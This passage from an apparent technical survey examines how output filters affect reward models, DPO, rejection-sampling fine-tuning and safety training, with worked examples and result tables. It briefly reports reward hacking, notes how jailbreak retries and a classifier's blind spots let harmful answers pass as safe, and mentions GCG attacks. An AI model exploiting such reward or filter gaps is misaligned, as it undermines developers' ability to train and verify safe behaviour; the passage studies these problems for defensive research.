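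Hidden reasoning also requires a sum. Many models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the user sees only the answer or a summary of the reasoning. The probability of answer a is

P(a) = Σ π(r) × π(a | r), summed over every possible chain of reasoning r

Suppose a model says "yes" with probability 0.99 after two-thirds of its chains of thought and 0.02 after the rest. Its overall probability of "yes" is 0.67, but a probe placed after any single chain gives 0.99 or 0.02. Scoring the answer without any reasoning measures a different quantity. Someone who can run the model can estimate the overall probability by sampling many chains and averaging the probability of the answer. An outsider who has only a summary of the reasoning can't reproduce the context in which the model wrote the answer.

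Estimating how often a model produces a rare harmful output is easier, because it doesn't require the probability of any particular answer. Angell and colleagues show that their method extends to reasoning models if each weight uses the probabilities of the reasoning and the answer together, while the judge reads only the answer. The same approach works for edited outputs if the operator samples token sequences, weights them by their original probabilities, applies the filter and edits, and then has the judge read what the user would have received.

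## Reward models and fine-tuning on accepted outputs

Outputs that pass a filter often become training data. Developers may ask people to compare pairs of them and train a reward model on the results, or fine-tune a new model on the accepted text. The acceptance probability cancels in one common form of preference training, and fine-tuning on accepted outputs is meant to reproduce the filtered policy. But neither kind of data contains direct information about the outputs the filter removed.

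### The Bradley-Terry model

People usually find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score each one. The Bradley-Terry model turns such comparisons into scores. It assumes that every answer x to a prompt has a score r(x) and that

P(x preferred to y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

If "tea" scores one point higher than "juice", people prefer "tea" 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

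Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, apart from a constant, this loss is proportional to an average KL divergence between people's true preference probabilities and the model's predictions, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If the model is correctly specified, meaning that some set of scores reproduces every true preference probability, those scores minimise the loss however often each pair appears.

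### Fewer comparisons on some subjects

Suppose a filter rejects 90% of a model's answers to questions about poisons, and a developer keeps only pairs in which both answers pass. About 1% of the pairs on this subject survive. If the filter's decision depends only on the text of the answers, filtering doesn't change how people judge a surviving pair. A correctly specified reward model therefore still converges to the right scores, but its estimates for questions about poisons are noisier because they are based on less data.

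Filtering does bias a reward model that can't represent the true preferences. Suppose people prefer the more detailed answer 73% of the time for cooking and 27% of the time for poisons, but the reward model uses the same weight for detail on both subjects. With equal numbers of pairs on each subject, it predicts 50% for both. After the filter removes 99% of the pairs about poisons, it predicts 73% for both. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which a feature shared by most winning answers, such as a polite tone, gains weight even for prompts where it is irrelevant.

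In a synthetic test with 131,072 comparisons, Pukdee and colleagues found that predicted preferences were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley-Terry model was correct and 6.6 points when it was not. They warn that the model may be wrong when the winner of a pair is an edited version of the loser. A system that edits its outputs could easily produce such pairs.

Removing pairs can also leave groups of answers with no comparisons linking them. If people compare tea with juice and beer with gin, but never a soft drink with an alcoholic one, the data can't determine the difference in score between the two groups. Pukdee and colleagues define a measure of connectivity that is low when the comparisons give little information about the score differences that matter in the test. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all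 on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions.

| Training data | Score margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two datasets that emphasise safety had the lowest connectivity and accuracy. High connectivity isn't enough by itself, since SHP had the highest connectivity but smaller gaps between its scores than UltraFeedback.

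### Errors shared by the filter and the labels

More data can't remove the bias if the filter's decisions depend on the labels. Suppose people prefer answer x to answer y 60% of the time. An automated quality check rates x higher and discards, as probable mistakes, half of the comparisons that y won. In the remaining data x wins 75% of the time, and the gap between the reward model's scores for x and y grows from 0.41 to 1.10.

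Using one classifier as both filter and labeller causes a related problem. In the earlier jailbreak example with unlimited retries, 16% of the accepted answers were harmful. An independent labeller could find most of them, but the classifier used as the filter would label them all harmless. Its error rate would therefore be 16% on the accepted answers, although it was below 1% on all samples.

### Outputs that never appear in the data

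If the filter always rejects alcohol, people only compare tea with juice. The loss is then the same whether the reward model gives beer a score of −10 or +10. The score it gives beer depends on how it generalises from other answers.

Reweighting can't repair this, because it only changes how much each training pair counts in the loss, and no pair involves beer. The method in *Patterning in Practice* (2026) estimates how giving more weight to each training pair would change the loss on parts of a benchmark, uses these estimates to calculate one weight per pair, and retrains the reward model. This can reduce reliance on surface cues, but only by using pairs already in the dataset.

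The missing scores do no harm if the reward model only scores answers that have passed the same filter. But if a developer uses the reward model to train a policy without the filter, reinforcement learning may steer the policy toward outputs that the filter would have rejected and that mistakenly get high scores. In that case, the developer needs labels for a sample of rejected outputs, or a rule that gives such outputs a low reward.

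### Reward models outside their training data

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) distinguishes prompt shift, in which the prompts differ from those in a reward model's training data, from response shift, in which the prompts are alike but the answers come from another distribution. An output filter can cause both, because blocking all of a prompt's answers removes that prompt from the data, and blocking only some of them changes the mix of answers.

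Reward models sometimes cope well with such shifts. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) tested LLaMA reward models on 69 distribution shifts and found that they generalised remarkably well across extreme ones. This was partly because they tended to give higher scores to text with low perplexity, which would be little help against fluent harmful answers. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports that strong models trained on labels from weaker ones could look successful on data like their training set but still fail on other preference datasets.

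Reinforcement learning adds a shift that grows during training, as the policy moves towards whatever scores well. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracked this for rewards based on lists of grading criteria. In a run on medical questions, the training reward and a separate "gold" score on a different test set rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The training reward kept rising to 72%, but by step 600 the policy was worse than at step 240.

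Better rewards can avoid this, at least in short runs on questions with known answers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked a judge model's reward against the answer key for all 25,600 samples in each training run. The judge's calibration did not include the policy's answers, yet its average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout 100 steps of training.

Distance from the training data is also an unreliable warning sign. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compared policies trained with different penalty strengths. Stronger penalties produced answers closer to the reward models' training data, but the reward models disagreed more about those answers. The paper links this disagreement to the answers' low diversity. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends tracking several signals during training, including score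 distributions, rejection rates and answers with unusually high rewards but weak independent support. None of these experiments used an output filter to remove the training data, so how much harm a given filter does is still unknown.

### Why Z cancels in DPO

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the optimal policy for KL-regularised training, π*(x) = π_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β) / C. Solving for the reward gives

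r(x) = β ln [π*(x)/π_ref(x)] + β ln C

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so β ln C cancels. The trainer can therefore fit the policy directly by minimising

−ln σ(β ln [π(winner)/π_ref(winner)] − β ln [π(loser)/π_ref(loser)])

The term β ln [π(x)/π_ref(x)] is called the implicit reward of x.

If both answers to a prompt passed the same whole-output filter, the policy's acceptance probability Z cancels out of the preference loss. Filtering adds −log Z to the policy's logprob for both the winning and the losing answer, so subtracting one logprob from the other removes it. The reference model's acceptance probability cancels for the same reason. Raw logprobs therefore give exactly the loss for the filtered policy against the filtered reference, even if Z changes during training.

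The loss also does not directly limit the acceptance probability Z. Suppose training divides the probabilities of tea and juice by ten and moves the removed probability to beer. The ratio of tea to juice stays the same, so the loss on accepted pairs does not change, but Z falls from 0.65 to 0.065 and the average number of draws rises from 1.5 to 15.

With token masks, the correction does not cancel, because it is the product of the kept masses, which differs between outputs. In the earlier two-token example, the kept mass was 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. If the trainer takes the policy's logprobs without the mask and the reference's logprobs with it, the implicit rewards of the two permitted outputs differ by 2.2β before any training.

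Using raw logprobs for both models removes this initial error, but raw logprobs still don't describe the masked system. If training raises the probability of the permitted token after A from 0.1 to 0.5, the implicit reward of the A output rises by 1.6β. A masked sampler would still produce that output 60% of the time, because the mask permits only one token after A. A developer who wants to train the masked distribution needs masked logprobs for both models.

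A pair may also consist of an accepted winner and a loser that the filter blocked. The loser has probability zero under a filtered reference, so its logprob is minus infinity. If the policy is unfiltered, the loser's implicit reward and the loss are both infinite. If the policy is filtered too, the ratio of policy to reference probability is zero divided by zero. Using raw logprobs for both models avoids the problem, and the pair then trains the policy to make the blocked answer less likely relative to the winner.

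### Implicit rewards and reworded answers

A DPO-trained model can serve as a reward model, but it may generalise differently from a reward model with a separate scoring layer. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from the same language models with the same data and loss. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four preferred answers that agreed and four rejected answers that disagreed.

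Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases of those answers, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored about 2%, which means the implicit models nearly always preferred the wrong answer. Explicit models score the language model's internal representation of an answer, which tends to reflect its meaning. An implicit reward depends on particular tokens, and raising the logprob of one token can lower that of a synonym that could fill the same position.

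In tests on ordinary chat data with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, explicit reward models were also more robust than implicit ones to paraphrase and translation. Implicit models did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. On a graph puzzle, Razin and colleagues found that implicit models ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly without being able to generate a single correct solution. They therefore reject the explanation that implicit models struggle because they must learn to write good answers as well as judge them.

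Filtering could make this weakness matter more. If a filter blocks certain phrasings, the comparisons cover only the phrasings that pass, and a DPO-trained model may score a reworded version of a blocked answer unreliably.

### Fine-tuning on accepted outputs

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning needs no comparisons. The developer samples outputs from a model, keeps those that pass a filter and trains a new model to predict them. For one prompt, the average loss is

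−Σ filtered(x) ln π_new(x) = entropy of the filtered policy + KL(filtered ‖ π_new)

Training can't change the filtered policy's entropy, so it minimises the KL divergence from that policy to the new model. In the drinks example, the original model has a loss of 0.97 on accepted answers. A perfect copy of the filtered policy has a loss of 0.54, and the difference of 0.43 is −log Z.

A low loss is a weak guarantee of safety. A new model that gives accepted answers in the right proportions but still produces rejected ones 1% of the time has a loss only 0.01 nats above the minimum. Kim and colleagues add that fine-tuning never reduces a token's probability exactly to zero, so enforcing a rule without exceptions still requires a filter.

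Filtering also changes how much each prompt counts. If the developer draws the same number of samples for every prompt, each prompt contributes in proportion to its acceptance probability, so the prompts where the model most needs to change supply the least data.

### Choosing training pairs by rejection sampling

The filter need not be yes-or-no. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, used a random acceptance rule to choose better training pairs for DPO. People's comparisons usually involve answers from older or different models. Ideally, the pairs would come from the optimal policy that DPO is trying to estimate. Their method, RSO, approximates this:

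1. Train a reward model on the human comparisons.
2. Sample 64 answers to each prompt from a fine-tuned starting model.
3. Accept each answer with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward among the answers not yet accepted, and continue until there are eight.
4. Pair up the accepted answers, label each pair with the reward model and train on the pairs.

An answer's original probability multiplied by this acceptance probability is proportional to π_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β), so the accepted answers follow the optimal policy. With β = 0.5, an answer scoring one point below the best has a 14% chance of acceptance. As β approaches zero, the rule keeps only the highest-scoring answers, and when β is very large it accepts nearly everything.

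The starting model generated answers at temperature 0.7 with top-k 40, so the accepted answers approximate the optimum for that truncated distribution rather than for the model's full distribution. This doesn't by itself bias the DPO loss, which is valid for pairs from any source, but it limits which answers the pairs cover.

The table shows results for a 770-million-parameter model trained with the DPO loss. The three automatic measures are win rates against reference answers. The gold reward model is a separate reward model trained on the same human data as the first, and PaLM 2-L is a large language model used as a judge. In the last column, people chose the best of three answers, one from each method.

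| Task and source of pairs | Training reward model | Gold reward model | PaLM 2-L | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, human comparisons | 84.4% | 76.1% | 67.7% | 21% |
| Summaries, starting model | 88.6% | 78.1% | 69.0% | 10% |
| Summaries, RSO | 92.4% | 82.2% | 71.9% | 48% |
| Dialogue, human comparisons | 51.6% | 36.1% | 24.0% | 15% |
| Dialogue, starting model | 85.1% | 58.7% | 39.6% | 22% |
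| Dialogue, RSO | 86.9% | 59.2% | 41.0% | 31% |

RSO did best on every measure, but the training reward model overstated some of the gains. That model was used to select the answers, label the pairs and choose the final version of each trained model, so any errors in it affected all three steps. On dialogue, RSO's gain over training on human comparisons was 35 points by this reward model, 23 by the gold reward model and 17 by PaLM 2-L. On summaries, training on pairs from the starting model improved all three automatic scores, yet people chose the resulting summaries only half as often as those from training on human comparisons. Liu and colleagues report that a different loss function raised the reward on summaries but lowered the PaLM 2-L judge's score, which they attribute to reward hacking.

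### Filtering with a proof checker

A training method is easier to study when the filter never makes mistakes. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The training target is the original model's distribution restricted to correct proofs, with their relative probabilities unchanged.

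Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for correct proofs and a KL penalty has almost the same target as fine-tuning on accepted proofs. If the original model is right 1% of the time and the penalty's coefficient β is 0.1, the optimal model is right 99.6% of the time, and correct proofs keep their relative probabilities. But in practice, such training often makes a model's outputs less varied.

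Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of variety under reinforcement learning to the direction of the KL divergence. Suppose a problem has two correct proofs, equally likely under the target, and the trained model always writes the same one. Reinforcement learning minimises the divergence from the model to the target, which is only 0.69 nats here. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning minimises the divergence from the target to the model, which is infinite because the model gives the other proof zero probability. Many recent training runs also drop the KL penalty, which leaves nothing to preserve variety.

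Their method, α-DPG, moves between the two directions by giving each correct proof a weight based on

(target probability / current probability)^(1 − α)

If the current model writes the two proofs 90% and 10% of the time, the rarer proof has nine times the weight of the more common one at α = 0, three times at α = 0.5, and almost the same weight when α is close to 1. Calculating the target probability requires Z, which the trainer estimates from the samples already drawn for each problem.

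They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 problems, then used 200 others to measure the chance that one attempt succeeds and the chance that at least one of 256 does. With one attempt, GRPO without a KL penalty did far better than the original model, but the original model overtook it by 16 attempts. For one problem, GRPO produced the same proof 16 times. With α = 0.25, the new method had the highest success rate of any method at 256 attempts and still beat the original model at one. With α at 0.995 or above, it matched reinforcement learning at one attempt, and its outputs were usually more varied.

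These results come from a single model and task. At low α, the method is unstable unless the trainer caps the largest weights.

### Fine-tuning on a model's own refusals

Safety training often copies answers from a larger model, which can damage the smaller model's reasoning. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) instead uses answers that the model wrote itself and a guard model accepted, with the aim of staying close to the model's own filtered policy.

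A model that readily answers harmful requests writes few acceptable responses to them. THINKSAFE therefore adds an instruction during data generation, only to harmful prompts, saying that the prompt is harmful and that the model should refuse. It removes the instruction before training. The safety classifier Llama-Guard-3 filters all the responses, including those to harmless prompts.

The instruction raises the acceptance rate but can also change the proportions of accepted answers. Suppose two acceptable refusals each have a probability of 2%, and the instruction raises these probabilities to 60% and 20%. Acceptance rises from 4% to 80%, and the accepted distribution moves 0.13 nats away from the model's own filtered policy. The paper bounds this distortion by ln(1 + V), where V is the variance of the increase factors divided by the square of their mean. The factors here are 30 and 10,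 so the bound is 0.22 nats.

The table shows results for several open reasoning models. The safety score averages the rates of harmful answers on three benchmarks and the rate of refusals on harmless prompts, so lower is better. The reasoning score is average accuracy on four benchmarks.

| Model | Safety score before | After | Reasoning before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2 | 29.7 | 45.0 | 44.0 |
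| Qwen3-4B | 22.6 | 5.1 | 74.5 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6 | 4.5 | 76.1 | 78.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 50.2 | 42.2 | 53.8 | 57.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.1 | 19.1 | 67.7 | 67.6 |

THINKSAFE had the best safety score in six of seven main comparisons with other fine-tuning methods. On Qwen3-0.6B, it beat GRPO on safety (29.7 against 37.0) in about a seventh of the time, though GRPO gave slightly better reasoning.

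Filtering without the instruction left Qwen3-8B with a safety score of 21.3, slightly worse than before training. This version kept a prompt only if all five sampled answers passed, so a prompt with an acceptance probability of 0.9 had a 59% chance of being kept, and one with 0.1 had a 1 in 100,000 chance. The data therefore came almost entirely from prompts that the model already answered safely. A rule that kept any accepted answer would have been a fairer test of the instruction.

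Llama-Guard-3 both filtered the training data and counted harmful answers on the three benchmarks. If it misses a certain kind of harmful answer, answers of that kind can enter the training data and also be counted as safe in the evaluation. Lee and colleagues used a different classifier to measure refusals of harmless prompts, so this problem doesn't affect that part of the score.

### Training towards the filter and keeping it

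Because fine-tuning alone can't enforce a strict rule, Kim and colleagues combine it with a filter in a method called GUARD. They train a new model to approximate the original's filtered policy, then draw from the new model until an output passes. The training objective splits into two parts:

KL(filtered ‖ new model) = KL(filtered ‖ delivered) − ln(new acceptance probability)

Suppose a new model answers "tea" 60% of the time, "juice" 30% and an alcoholic drink 10%. The divergence on the left is 0.131, of which 0.105 comes from outputs the filter still rejects and 0.025 from error in what users receive. Neither part can be negative, so lowering the total tightens the limit on both the number of retries and the error.

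In one test, Gemma-2B had to write 30 tokens of text containing the word "amazing". Training raised its acceptance rate from 0.23% to 41.6%, which cut the average number of draws from 435 to 2.4. In another, a GPT-2 model had to give stories with sad openings a happy ending, and training raised its acceptance rate from 0.5% to 30.6%. A higher acceptance rate also means a smaller correction to the logprob of a delivered output. For Gemma, the correction fell from 6.1 to 0.9 nats, and it is now added to the trained model's logprob instead of the original model's.

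Fine-tuning on accepted outputs worked less well because the samples always came from the original model. At an acceptance rate of 0.23%, 800,000 samples yield about 1,800 training examples. The better method samples from the model being trained and weights each accepted output by its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the current model. As the model improves, more of its samples are accepted, which gives it more training examples.

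Prompting the model to use the word "amazing" also raised acceptance, but it made the outputs less varied and moved the word towards the beginning of the text. Kim et al. got the best results by using the prompt only at the start of training, when few samples would otherwise pass. The THINKSAFE instruction is a similar prompt, so it may also make refusals less varied.

### Bad outputs that become too rare to train against

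Reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when it samples one, and such samples become rare as training succeeds. A filter placed before the trainer removes the outputs it rejects from the start, so training never directly lowers their probability.

In a small softmax model, penalizing a bad output lowers its logprob more and more slowly. Suppose the bad output has probability p and a reward of −1, and all other outputs have a reward of 0. The average policy gradient lowers ln p at a rate roughly proportional to p, so each tenfold reduction in p takes about ten times as many steps as the one before. If the trainer could always sample the bad output and lower its logprob directly, ln p would fall at a roughly constant rate, so each tenfold reduction would take about the same number of steps.

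*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans et al., 2025) introduces RePULSe, a training method that aims to make undesirable outputs less likely. It uses a target distribution proportional to π(x) exp(−βr(x)), which favours outputs that have low rewards but are still fairly likely under the current policy. A second model learns to sample from this distribution, and importance weights correct the remaining mismatch. Training then lowers the policy's log-probabilities for these samples while ordinary reinforcement learning continues on the policy's own samples.

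The second model learns by minimising the KL divergence from the target to its own distribution, so that it covers many kinds of bad output instead of repeating one. It has to keep learning because the target changes with the policy. Angell and colleagues used a deliberately unsafe version of the model in a similar way to measure rare harmful answers.

In a toy test, DistilGPT2 completed the phrase "This man is a" with up to two tokens, which let the researchers calculate exactly the total probability of offensive completions. Standard methods reduced this probability quickly at first and then made little progress. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

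Larger tests used models with 135 million and about 1 billion parameters, 20,000 prompts and answers of up to 20 or 100 tokens. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average reward and the rate of bad outputs, despite making only half as many policy updates for the same number of samples. It also appeared to reduce the success of GCG attacks, though the test covered only ten prompts. In these tests, an output counted as bad only if the training reward model scored it below a threshold, so harmful answers that this model overrated would not count.

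Zhao and colleagues expect the advantage to depend on training the policy almost to convergence. With weaker KL penalties, where training takes longer, standard methods given twice as many policy updates did better. A policy that already writes very few bad outputs may also give the second model too little to learn from. A model trained to produce a capable system's worst outputs would be dangerous if someone stole or leaked it.
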